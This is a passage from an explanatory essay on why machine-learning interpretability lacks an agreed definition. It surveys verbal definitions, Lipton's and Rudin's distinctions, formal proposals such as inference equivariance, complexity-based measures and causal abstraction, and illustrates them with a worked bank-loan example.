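
Every weight and activation that affects an ordinary network's output is on its computation path, so the criterion depends mostly on what "understandable" means. For example, researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer by swapping its "spider" direction for "ant". The "spider" direction has a readable name and affects the answer, so the criterion, taken literally, would make it a built-in explanation even though nobody designed the model to be readable.

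Gao and colleagues instead class such interventions as post-hoc, and object that many small causal effects are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. They could exclude the "spider" direction by requiring that engineers made the part understandable on purpose. But then two networks with identical weights could get different labels if engineers had trained one on labelled concepts and an analyst had discovered the same concepts in the other after training. The criterion would again depend on a model's history, which it had avoided for B-cos models.

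They could instead require that people understand everything on the path. The bank's three-weight formula would pass. CoCoMix and Steerling-8B would fail because of their side channels, and so would a strict concept bottleneck, because nobody can read the network that turns an X-ray into concept scores. They could relax this by measuring how much of the output passes through understandable parts, but a bone-spur score with the patient's age hidden in it would still count in full. A readable label is not enough to make a part understandable, so they would have to decide what is before calculating that share.

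## Why is there no agreed definition of interpretability?

Any test that depends on whether people can understand a part of a model is only as clear as the word "understand". Researchers have proposed many definitions of interpretability, most of them a sentence long. These five are typical:

- Doshi-Velez and Kim define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".
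- Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work from philosophy and psychology, borrows a definition from Biran and Cotton: "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision".
- Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, who designed MMD-critic, call a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently.
- Murdoch and colleagues define an activity instead of a property. Interpretable machine learning, for them, is extracting relevant knowledge from a model, and knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.
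- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, uses "interpretability" for the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's intended purpose.

A person can predict a decision or understand its cause, and can do either without the other, but the definitions based on these two abilities are easy to confuse. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) attributes the definition about prediction to Miller and to Biran and Cotton as well, although Miller's article uses the one about causes.

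### Two models that the definitions rank differently

Suppose that a data company sells the bank two measurements of each applicant, *A* and *B*, but keeps secret what they measure. The bank trains a simple model on them:

score = 2*A* − *B*

The model approves everyone who scores above 1.5, so an applicant with *A* = 1.2 and *B* = 0.7 scores 1.7 and gets her loan. By contrast, Caruana and colleagues built a GA²M that adds up more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital, but doctors can understand its inputs, such as the number of earlier hospital stays.

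| What makes a model interpretable | Formula with *A* and *B* | Readmission model |
|---|---|---|
| A user can predict its output (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo) | Yes, by mental arithmetic | Not without a computer |
| An observer can understand the cause of a decision (Miller) | No | Largely |
| Someone can explain it in understandable terms (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | No | Largely |
| People can extract knowledge relevant to them (Murdoch and colleagues) | Rarely | Yes, for a doctor asking about one patient |
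| Its output has a clear meaning for its purpose (NIST) | Yes | Yes |

On the most natural reading, the formula ranks above the hospital model under the definition about prediction and below it under the definition about causes. Researchers therefore can't reach agreement just by deciding how much understanding is enough. Some of these judgments are debatable. For example, one could argue that the high value of *A* caused the approval, and that the loan officer understands this without knowing what *A* is.

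### Why no type of model is interpretable in itself

Many papers avoid the problem by using a type of model that people already consider interpretable, such as a decision tree. Kim and Doshi-Velez challenged this habit with the clapping and stomping exercise in their 2017 tutorial. They used the same input for three of the trees: a conference (ICML), a year (2017), a continent (Australia), an animal (kangaroo) and the weather (sunny). The first tree had three questions, the second ten, and the third more than 20.

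The presenters then showed a list of 13 everyday rules, followed by a single rule that gave 15 alternative conditions for going to the beach, the last of which was "just feel like it". The slides include no scores, so this was a demonstration and not an experiment, but it illustrates how a tree or a rule can be easy or hopeless to follow depending on its size.

A model's size can also matter for one task and not for another. A full decision tree with ten levels contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 questions, but each loan applicant answers only ten of them. An official could check one refusal in a minute or two, but she could not keep the whole tree in her head and say what kinds of people it refuses.

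In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton separates three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent:

- **Simulatability** means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton suggests that it has two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single output. The tree with 1,023 questions has only the second.
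- **Decomposability** means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The formula with *A* and *B* is simulatable but not decomposable.
- **Algorithmic transparency** means that people understand the training procedure.

What counts as a reasonable time to simulate a model is subjective, but Lipton points out that human abilities limit the range of plausible answers. Nobody can simulate a linear model with a million inputs. By this standard, a small neural network can be more transparent than a very large linear model or a very deep tree.

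Decomposability can mislead even when every input has a clear name. Lipton's example is a linear model of the risk of flu, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on the other inputs. The following invented figures show how this can happen:

| People who caught flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| 65 and over | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
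| Everyone | 25 of 100 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The weight on vaccination is +5 percentage points when vaccination is the only input, because most of the vaccinated people are old, but it becomes −10 points when age is also an input. Both models are small enough that a reader could say what every part means, yet anyone who took the first weight as the effect of the vaccine would be badly wrong.

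Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but to match a deep network's accuracy they often need heavily processed inputs, which may no longer mean much. Lipton and colleagues found this with medical records, where linear models came close to a neural network only by losing decomposability.

### Different people and different purposes

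People disagree about the definition partly because understanding depends on who is trying to understand. A slide from the 2017 tutorial shows two lists of the same 11 letters, "LMCI, AIU, PSNI" and "ICML, UAI, NIPS". A machine-learning researcher can remember the second list at a glance because it consists of three familiar conference names, which psychologists call chunks. Most other people would have to memorise the letters in both lists. Counting letters therefore can't predict how hard a list is for a given reader to remember, and counting a model's rules has the same weakness as a measure of how hard the model is to understand.

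People also want interpretability for different purposes. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) imagines a researcher who says that doctors won't accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton asks what exactly they won't accept. If a doctor doubts that the network works on patients like hers, a trial at her own hospital might satisfy her. If she has to tell a patient why he needs surgery, she needs reasons that apply to him. If she wants to learn about the disease, she needs a pattern that holds for many patients and a reason to think it is causal. A single method is unlikely to meet all three needs.

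How much time people have to understand an explanation also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that people making decisions at a patient's bedside must understand one quickly, while a scientist can spend days on it.

In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, Lipton still called the word "interpretability" "badly overloaded". He said that a randomly chosen paper will claim or hint that it addresses trust, insight, fairness or causality. In the same collection, Melanie Mitchell called interpretability one of the most important challenges for deep learning, while Kyunghyun Cho thought it extremely useful but perhaps not necessary for building and deploying systems. Cho also said that language models' explanations of themselves have nothing to do with interpretability, though Lipton's earlier article counts explanations in words as a form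 of it.

### What counts as an explanation?

Several definitions rely on the word "explain", which philosophers have argued about for much longer than computer scientists. In a theory Hempel and Oppenheim set out in 1948, an explanation is a kind of logical proof, in which general laws and particular facts together imply the event. On this account, a printout of all 12,301 parameters of the bank's small network, together with an applicant's 20 inputs, would explain her score perfectly, because the score follows from them by arithmetic, but hardly anyone would call the network interpretable for that reason. Other philosophers require an explanation to give some sense of the mechanism, which means leaving out most of the detail, and someone has to decide which parts.

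Miller argues that people make this choice by comparing what happened with something that didn't. In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, which being hot would explain equally well.

The same thing happens with the bank's three-weight formula. The applicant who owes 12 scores 1.4 and doesn't get a loan. If she asks why the formula would have approved her last month, when she owed 10, the answer is her debt. If she asks why it approved a colleague with the same income and debt, the answer may be that he has held his job two years longer and scores 1.8. Both answers are correct, so a method that returns a single list of reasons depends on an assumption about which question she is asking.

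Researchers also disagree about where explanations are. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a trained network which generalises to new cases already contains explanations, which researchers uncover. For Miller, explaining is partly social, because it transfers knowledge to someone and depends on what that person already believes. If explanations are inside the network, researchers could in principle find one without knowing who will read it, whereas on Miller's view they would need to know, at least if the explanation is for everyday use.

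Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation has to be true. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that the dispute over attention weights was partly about whether an explanation must be faithful by definition. Suppose again that the bank's letter blames an applicant's debts when the network actually relied on her postcode. The letter counts as an explanation only if explanations can be unfaithful. In that case, it may meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition because it is in understandable terms. Later researchers dealt with this by separating faithful explanations from plausible ones, which is clearer than arguing over what "explanation" means.

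In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues want philosophers to help clarify the concepts that interpretability researchers use. Philosophers could well help separate questions like these, but their own disagreements suggest they can't supply a ready-made definition.

### Are "interpretability" and "explainability" the same thing?

Miller treats interpretability and explainability as equivalent, and Murdoch and colleagues include explainable, intelligible and transparent machine learning under a single definition. Rudin treats interpretability and explainability almost as opposites. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an early version of her 2019 article, she contrasts the explainability of black boxes with the interpretability of models. Saphra and Wiegreffe summarise her distinction as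 saying that people can interpret a model designed for understanding but can only explain a black box. They add that most researchers abandoned the distinction as they came to reject her argument against explaining black boxes.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) treats interpretation and explanation as two separate steps. A physicist interprets a model by working out how it gets from input to output, then explains it by connecting those findings to existing physics. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant, because its form would be the same.

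| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | How well people can understand the cause of a decision | The same |
| Rudin | A model that people can understand by design | An account of a black box |
| Gambhir and colleagues | How a model works | How the model relates to scientific knowledge |
| NIST | What an output means for its purpose | How a system works |

NIST and Gambhir and colleagues use "explainable" and "interpretable" in almost opposite ways. If an engineer shows how a network calculates its output, NIST would call the network more explainable, while Gambhir and colleagues would call it more interpretable. Unlike the dispute about explanation, this disagreement is only about words, and a paper can avoid it by saying which meaning it uses.

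### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

A more specific word might be expected to help. "Mechanistic interpretability" is a common name for research on the internals of networks, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use it in four ways:

- In a narrow technical sense, it means finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
- In a broad technical sense, it means any study of a network's internals.
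- In a narrow cultural sense, it means work by a particular community of researchers.
- In a broad cultural sense, it means all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A linear probe that finds information about age in the bank's network is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because it doesn't test whether the network uses the information. Some researchers also require a complete causal path from input to output.

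Even a well-known success would not meet the strictest definition of interpretability. Researchers found induction heads, pairs of components that locate an earlier "A" and then whatever followed it, and used them to explain how a language model given "ABABA" predicts "B". To meet the definition, they would also have to explain how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it turns the result into a prediction.

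Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion over the term "mechanistic interpretability" to the history of the field. Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish his study of circuits in image networks from methods that highlight important pixels, and first used it publicly in 2020. When he and others turned to language models in 2021, researchers in that area had been probing networks and analysing neurons since at least 2016. Many newcomers came from outside the field out of worry about the dangers of AI, and they published on forums that the older community did not read. People increasingly used "mechanistic" to indicate which community had done the work.

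As a result, the classification of work as mechanistic stopped making technical sense. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for it, which used patching to edit a model. Mechanistic researchers later adopted gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah had wanted to distinguish from his own. Longer-established interpretability researchers then began to use the "mechanistic" label too, partly because it attracted students and funding.

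Both Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the older field, so this is partly an insider's account, and some of its evidence comes from social media posts. But a difference in methods does not easily explain the guide's odd classification. The case also suggests a cause of disagreement unrelated to the concept's difficulty. Researchers usually settle a term's meaning by arguing about it at the same conferences and in the same journals, and for several years these two groups mostly did not meet.

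### Splitting the word up or dropping it

Lipton responds to the confusion by splitting interpretability into several ideas and requiring anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify which one they mean. For example, "this decision tree is interpretable" would become "a loan officer can follow any path through this tree in under a minute", which a reader can test. For post-hoc methods, he asks researchers to state an objective and show that the method achieves it.

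In *Against Interpretability* (2019), the philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that the problems behind the demand for it often have other solutions. For example, if the bank worries that its network is unfair to people in the south, it can compare the network's decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in address, without having to understand the network.

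This works well for problems that someone has already identified, but less well for the ones that concern Doshi-Velez and Kim, where nobody has thought of the goal or the fault in advance. For example, nobody was looking for the asthma rule. Krishnan could reply that reading the model to find unexpected faults is a specific purpose, which researchers could name without using the word "interpretability". That seems right, but they would still need models that people can read.

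### Defining it for a particular user and task

A less drastic response is to keep the word but define it relative to a person and a purpose. Murdoch and colleagues do this by making relevance depend on the audience. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach in medicine. He argues that a model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it could prevent doctors from making sure that the model works on new patients or from making good decisions with its help.

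The approach explains why the tree with 1,023 questions seems both interpretable and not. It is interpretable for an official who has to check one refusal, but not for a regulator who wants to know whom the bank tends to refuse. The drawback is that results for one audience don't automatically apply to another, so if loan officers understand a method, that is only weak evidence that applicants will.

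A definition that depends only on the user's reaction would also be dangerous, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Miller notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes win someone's trust better than the true cause. Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones. Any definition relative to a user therefore needs some condition to guard against this. Murdoch and colleagues require descriptive accuracy, roughly their term for faithfulness, as well as relevance.

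### Can research manage without a definition?

Barbiero and colleagues quote a claim from Kevin Murphy's 2023 textbook that interpretability has no universal, mathematical definition and never will. This is plausible if "universal" means that one standard must suit everyone, because users and their purposes differ. But a mathematical definition could still include the user as a variable, as Barbiero and colleagues propose.

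The lack of an agreed definition may not matter much, because sciences often make progress before they have exact definitions. Biologists still disagree about how to define life, and people used thermometers long before physicists could define temperature precisely. Gambhir and colleagues likewise adopt working definitions for their review and say it is still an open question whether these are good.

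Early thermometers had different scales, but they usually showed the same bath as the hotter of two, so people could compare results and gradually improve the instruments. Different definitions of interpretability can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so two teams that each report an improvement may have improved different things.

Barbiero and colleagues similarly object that existing definitions don't tell anyone how to design an interpretable model, which they say leaves the research "ill-posed". That goes too far, because researchers built additive models and concept bottlenecks without an agreed definition. But the objection is fair when comparing such designs, because calling one more interpretable than another has no clear meaning until someone specifies a measure.

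Doshi-Velez and Kim point to privacy and fairness, where formal definitions led to a good deal of rigorous research. Formal definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 80 of 100 northern applicants would repay a loan and 60 of 100 southern ones would. A bank that lent to exactly those 140 people would satisfy a definition that requires equal treatment of good borrowers, but it would violate one that requires equal approval rates, because it would approve 80% of northerners and only 60% of southerners. The bank can't use mathematics to decide which definition is fair, but it can see exactly what it has to choose between.

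## Can interpretability be defined mathematically?

The most direct attempt adds interpretability to the training objective as a condition. The bank would look for parameters θ that

minimise (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), such that *f*_θ is interpretable for *h*

where *h* stands for whoever has to understand the model, such as a loan officer. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues start from this form and point out that its key term has no definition. A training program can calculate the error for any θ, but it can't tell whether θ meets the condition.

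In place of a definition, engineers usually use a proxy that is easy to compute, such as the number of rules or nonzero weights. But a low count doesn't guarantee that people can understand the model. The beach rule from the 2017 tutorial counts as one rule despite its 15 conditions, and the formula 2*A* − *B* has only two weights, although the bank doesn't know what its inputs mean. Rudin's 2019 article discusses interpretability as a constraint of this kind, but she says that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others.

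### Getting the same answer by two routes

Barbiero and colleagues propose a replacement for the undefined term in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. A user can get an answer in her own words by two routes. She can run the model and translate its output, or she can translate the input and work out the answer herself. The model is interpretable to her if both routes always lead to the same place:

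τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)) for every input *x*

Here *m* is the model, *h* is the user's own reasoning and τ translates the model's variables into her words. They call this condition inference equivariance. It is a precise version of the older idea that a user should be able to predict a model's results. It is also based on a notion from logic, where one theory is interpretable in another if a translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second.

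Their example is a model with two inputs and one output, applied to pictures of the digits 0 and 1. The translation reads *X*₁ = 1 as "it is a one", *X*₂ = 1 as "it is red" and *Y* = 1 as "it is even". The first three rows below follow their example, and the fourth is an invented failure:

| Picture | *X*₁, *X*₂ | Model's output, translated | What the user infers | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
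| Red 0 | 0, 1 | *Y* = 1, even | Not a one, so even | Yes |
| Black 0 | 0, 0 | *Y* = 1, even | Not a one, so even | Yes |
| Black 1 | 1, 0 | *Y* = 0, not even | A one, so not even | Yes |
| Red 1 | 1, 1 | *Y* = 1, even | A one, so not even | No |

The model in the last row may have learned that red digits are even. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so they would call this model partially interpretable. The user is right in three rows out of four, but will be wrong half the time if half the pictures are red ones.

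A bad translation can also cause a failure. If τ translates both *X*₁ = 0 and *X*₁ = 1 as "it is a one", the user will infer "not even" for the black 0, although the model handled it correctly. The condition therefore applies to a model, a translation and a user together.

### What inference equivariance lets through

Barbiero and colleagues grant that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. The bank's small network, for example, is interpretable to a clerk who multiplies out all its weights by hand. At ten seconds per multiplication, she would need about 34 hours for each applicant. The definition is even easier to meet with a translation that turns every input and output into the word "yes" and a user who always answers "yes".

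They rule out the second case by requiring a sound translation, one that keeps each word true of the same objects. "Red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". They do not rule out the patient clerk, because interpretability in their account is relative to the user. That is reasonable, but the bank must still decide which users matter and how much work they can do, and most of the original disagreement was about those questions.

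Two routes can also lead to the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a model approves anyone with at least one of two concepts, "steady job" and "low debt", but training has swapped the labels. An applicant with a steady job and large debts then appears as someone with low debt and no steady job. The loan officer correctly infers that the model will approve her, but for the wrong reason. Barbiero and colleagues describe a similar swap, in which the Latin words for "zero" and "one" trade places. The answers alone can't reveal a swap like this, so someone has to compare the labels with examples whose meaning is already known.

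The condition is also hard to check. A picture of 100 pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that compared a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years, and testing a sample guarantees nothing about the rest. Barbiero and colleagues suggest comparing concepts instead. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations. This works if the concepts preserve everything in the picture that matters to the output and mean the same to the model as to the user. But the second requirement is a claim about every possible picture, so much of the checking has to be done on the network that detects the concepts.

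Counting rows overstates the difficulty when people can read the model. A clerk can check whether her scoring formula matches the bank's by comparing three weights, without going through the table.

A surrogate model adds a second comparison, because the surrogate has to match the network and the user's predictions have to match the surrogate. If a tree agrees with the bank's network on 95% of applicants and an officer predicts the tree's output correctly for 90%, the bank can be sure only that he predicts the network's output correctly for at least 85%.

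### The three premises of the Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero and colleagues (2026) describe the user in more detail, assuming a "bounded formal user" with a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. For this user, they state three premises and turn each into an equation that a program can check.

The first premise is that the model and the user agree on what words mean. Whenever the user thinks a word applies more to one object than to another, the model's score for that word must be higher too. Only the order matters, since the numbers themselves are a convention. If Δ*c*ʰ is the difference between the user's scores for two objects and Δ*c* is the difference between the model's, the constraint is

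[Δ*c*ʰ > 0] × γ(Δ*c*) = 0

The bracket equals 1 when the user's score rises and 0 otherwise. The penalty γ is 0 only when the model's score rises.

Suppose an officer rates the steadiness of three applicants as 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90. A model that gives 0.53, 0.51 and 0.90 has an average error of only 0.013, but it breaks the constraint because it reverses the first two applicants. A model that gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 satisfies the constraint because it keeps the order, even though its average error is 0.44. Barbiero and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment with randomly assigned scores, where the network with the lowest average error broke the order most often.

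They also used the premise to test existing models that handle both images and text. Three of these models ranked copies of one picture by redness. Their rankings clearly differed from the true order, and two of the models could change their answer depending on which picture came first.

In practice the pairs come from a dataset, which weakens the test. If steadier applicants in the bank's records always earn more, a score that measures income will put them in the right order and pass as a score for steadiness.

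The second premise is that fixing the concepts fixes the output, so nothing outside the shared vocabulary can influence a decision. The constraint compares gradients. With one concept *c* and one output *f*, it reduces to

1 − cos²(angle between ∇*c* and ∇*f*) = 0

Suppose the only concept is "ability to pay", which depends on income alone, while the score rises by 3 for each unit of income and by 4 for each kilometre between the applicant and the nearest branch. The score's gradient is (3, 4), the cosine of the angle between it and the concept's gradient is 3/5, and the violation is 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. If distance had no effect on the score, the violation would be zero.

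Only a value of zero means the same thing in any units. If the bank records distance in tens of kilometres, the gradient becomes (3, 40) and the violation rises to 0.99, although the model makes the same decisions. The equation is therefore better for testing whether a model meets the premise than for measuring how close it comes.

The premise also becomes trivial when there are too many concepts. With 20 inputs and 20 independent concepts, no input can change without changing some concept, so every model passes. The premise is more informative when a few concepts are enough to satisfy it. Barbiero and colleagues applied the constraint to Steerling-8B, leaving out its unknown concepts, and found that the violation fell below 0.1 with about 500 of the roughly 33,000 known concepts. They concede that 500 concepts are still hard to inspect.

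The third premise deals with that limit. The model may combine concepts only in ways that the user can reason about, and the researchers describe these ways by what leaves them unchanged. If a user can handle straight lines, for instance, then for every step δ the model must satisfy

*f*(*c*) = ½ [*f*(*c* + δ) + *f*(*c* − δ)]

At *c* = 3 with δ = 1, the function 2*c* + 1 gives 7, which is also the average of 9 and 5. The function *c*² gives 9, but the average of 16 and 4 is 10, so it fails the condition. For very small steps, the condition requires the second derivative to be zero. A weighted sum of 33,000 concepts would pass this test too. The theory can express a limit on the number of concepts, but somebody has to know what the limit should be.

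### From premises to a model, and what they assume

Engineers can add the three constraints to the training objective as penalties, which replaces the undefined condition with terms a program can calculate. Penalties make a model more likely to satisfy the premises but do not guarantee that it will, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Engineers can instead build the constraints into the model's structure. For example, a concept bottleneck without a side channel meets the second premise for every input.

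Barbiero and colleagues say that such structures can guarantee all three premises. But their proof for the first covers only the pairs of examples that engineers use to construct the concept scores, so a new pair could still come out in the wrong order. Their best language model also adds a residual to its concept-based part, so its full output can change while every concept stays the same.

The theory assumes that we know the user's vocabulary, how she ranks every pair of objects and which kinds of formula she can follow. Real loan officers may disagree about who is steady, and one officer may rate Ann above Bob, Bob above Carol and Carol above Ann. No numerical score can reproduce that ranking. Barbiero and colleagues accept that other users would need other premises, much as changing Euclid's postulates gives a different geometry, and they leave open whether their three premises are enough.

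They argue that once the premises are fixed, researchers can measure interpretability without a user study. That follows from the definition, but a study of actual officers would still be the natural way to find out whether the premises describe any of them.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

A different approach leaves the user out and measures how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) covers models whose inputs and output are all yes or no. It defines an explainability query as a question about what a model does with a particular input. The answer is always yes, no or a count, a format that *Hard to Explain* (2024) also uses.

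One class of models is then strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to a query, if the query falls in an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. Complexity classes group problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size. If a problem can be solved in polynomial time, which computer scientists treat as manageable, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

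An applicant who is refused a loan might want to know the least she would have to change to get it. The corresponding query is whether changing at most *k* inputs can reverse the decision. Barceló and colleagues prove that this query can be answered in polynomial time for linear models and decision trees, but is NP-complete for neural networks.

**For a linear model**, a computer ranks the possible changes by how far each moves the score towards the threshold, then makes the *k* largest. Suppose a steady job is worth 5 points, owning a home 3, low debt 2 and a guarantor 1, and the bank approves anyone with at least 9. An applicant with low debt and a guarantor has 3 points. A steady job would bring her to 8 and owning a home as well would bring her to 11, so she needs to change at least two inputs. With 100 inputs, the computer sorts 100 numbers instead of trying all 17 trillion ways of choosing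 ten inputs to change.

For a decision tree, the algorithm checks every endpoint that gives the opposite decision, counts how many answers on the path to it differ from the applicant's, and takes the smallest count. The tree with 1,023 questions has 1,024 endpoints and ten answers on each path, so about 10,000 comparisons are enough. The proof also covers more general diagrams in which branches can rejoin.

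**For a neural network**, the proof shows that a fast method would also solve a well-known hard problem called vertex cover. In one version of that problem, a town wants to station inspectors at as few junctions as possible so that every road has an inspector at one end. It's easy to build a network that checks a plan. There is one input *x* per junction, equal to 1 if an inspector stands there, and one middle unit for each road between junctions *u* and *v*:

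max(0, 1 − *x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ)

This unit is 1 if the road has no inspector and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 only if all the middle units are 0, so with no inspectors it outputs 0. The smallest change that reverses this output is to place inspectors at the smallest set of junctions that covers every road. Anyone who could always find the smallest change quickly could therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

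This agrees with the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than networks. The comparison between linear models and trees depends on the query:

| Query | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can *k* changes reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some *k* of the applicant's inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Harder still |
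| Do these particular inputs settle it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | As hard as NP-complete problems |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to approval? | Polynomial | Very hard to count exactly | Very hard to count exactly |

So a simple-sounding question can be hard to answer even about a decision tree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) examines the same problem for trees, rule lists and combinations of many trees, whose logic is fully open to inspection. Barceló and colleagues also show that, for networks whose weights have few digits, the first query is harder for deep networks with 36 layers than for shallow ones with 6, if a further unproven assumption holds.

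All these results describe the worst case as models grow. The bank's network has 20 inputs, and if each were yes or no, a computer could try all 1,048,576 combinations. The table also leaves out a difference between linear models and networks on the last query. A computer can approximate the count efficiently for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for networks in general.

The ranking can also depend on details that have little to do with how well people understand a model. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) reports that the difficulty of several queries about additive models depends on the type of input. For example, checking whether an input is redundant is strictly easier with continuous inputs than with discrete ones. If a bank recorded income in bands, its additive model's ranking could therefore change, though a loan officer would find the model's curves about as easy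 to read as before.

Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how far a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common beliefs about a subjective one. It succeeds at that modest aim, and they do not claim to have found the right notion. How hard a task is for a computer is at best an indirect guide to how hard it is for a person.

### Causal abstraction

None of these definitions determines whether an account of a network's inner workings is correct, because different calculations can give the same answers, as they did for 6 × 4. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of when a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, credits Geiger and colleagues with first using the idea to interpret AI models.

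The theory treats the network as a detailed causal model and the proposed algorithm as a simpler one. A researcher matches each step of the algorithm to a part of the network, then makes the same change to both and checks whether the network's behavior still matches the algorithm's. The usual change is an interchange intervention, a form of patching.

Suppose a network gives the same scores as the bank's three-weight formula, and an analyst thinks that it works in two steps:

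1. affordability = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt
2. score = affordability + 0.20 × years in job

The analyst believes that a particular unit holds affordability. One applicant earns 50, owes 12 and has held her job for 3 years, and she scores 1.4. A second applicant earns 60, owes 5 and has held his job for 1 year, so his affordability is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. The analyst copies the unit's value from the second applicant's run into the first's. If the analyst is right, the first applicant's new score will be his affordability plus the 0.6 for her years in her job, or 1.9 + 0.6 = 2.5.

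But the unit may instead combine debt with years in the job, with income added later. Its value for the second applicant is then −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and adding the first applicant's 2.0 for income gives 1.7. Both accounts give the same score for every ordinary applicant, so only the intervention can distinguish them. Either would satisfy the basic form of inference equivariance.

An exact match on every possible intervention is a demanding standard for a large network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on such networks as aiming for approximate causal abstraction, and Geiger and colleagues include degrees of faithfulness in their theory. They also use the theory to describe many existing methods, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering, which makes it easier to see what each method assumes.

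Causal abstraction doesn't measure how easy an algorithm is to understand. Every network is a perfect abstraction of itself, so a printout of all its parameters would pass every test.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even a readable algorithm that passes may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation. They trained networks on simple yes-or-no functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found no such guarantee at any stage:

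- Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the same network under causal tests.
- One algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

An even smaller network, designed by hand, shows how the first two can happen. It should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two identical units, *u*₁ and *u*₂, are 1 if at least one input is 1. Two more, *v*₁ and *v*₂, are 1 only if both inputs are. The network outputs 1 when

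*u*₁ + *u*₂ − 2*v*₁ − 2*v*₂ > 0

Each of these four units can be kept or deleted, which gives 16 possible circuits. Nine of them, those with at least one *u* and at least one *v*, still give the right output for all four possible inputs. Four of the nine have only two units, so preferring the smallest circuit still leaves four candidates. Two researchers could report circuits with no units in common, one saying that the network uses *u*₁ and *v*₁ and the other that it uses *u*₂ and *v*₂.

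They could also disagree about the circuit made of *u*₁ and *v*₁. One reading is "output 1 if *u*₁ is on and *v*₁ is off". Another is "output 1 if *u*₁ and *v*₁ differ". The two readings give different outputs only when *u*₁ is off and *v*₁ is on, which never happens with ordinary inputs. An intervention can force that combination, and the circuit then outputs 0, which fits only the first reading. Interventions do not always rule out all but one reading, however, since Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that passed their causal tests.

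The evidence comes from tiny networks and simple functions, and nobody can list every candidate explanation for a language model. Larger networks might leave less room for rival explanations, but they also have many more units and combinations of units where rivals could be found. An analyst who finds one circuit that works shouldn't assume it is the only one.

How much this matters depends on what the circuit is used for. Any of the four small circuits will do for predicting what happens on ordinary inputs, since their predictions there are the same. But their predictions differ for what would happen if an engineer deleted *u*₁ and *v*₁ to disable the behaviour. Someone who trusted the first circuit would expect the deletion to work, but *u*₂ and *v*₂ would still produce the behaviour.

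### What each definition captures and omits

The verbal definitions disagreed about whether the formula 2*A* − *B* is interpretable, and the mathematical ones do too:

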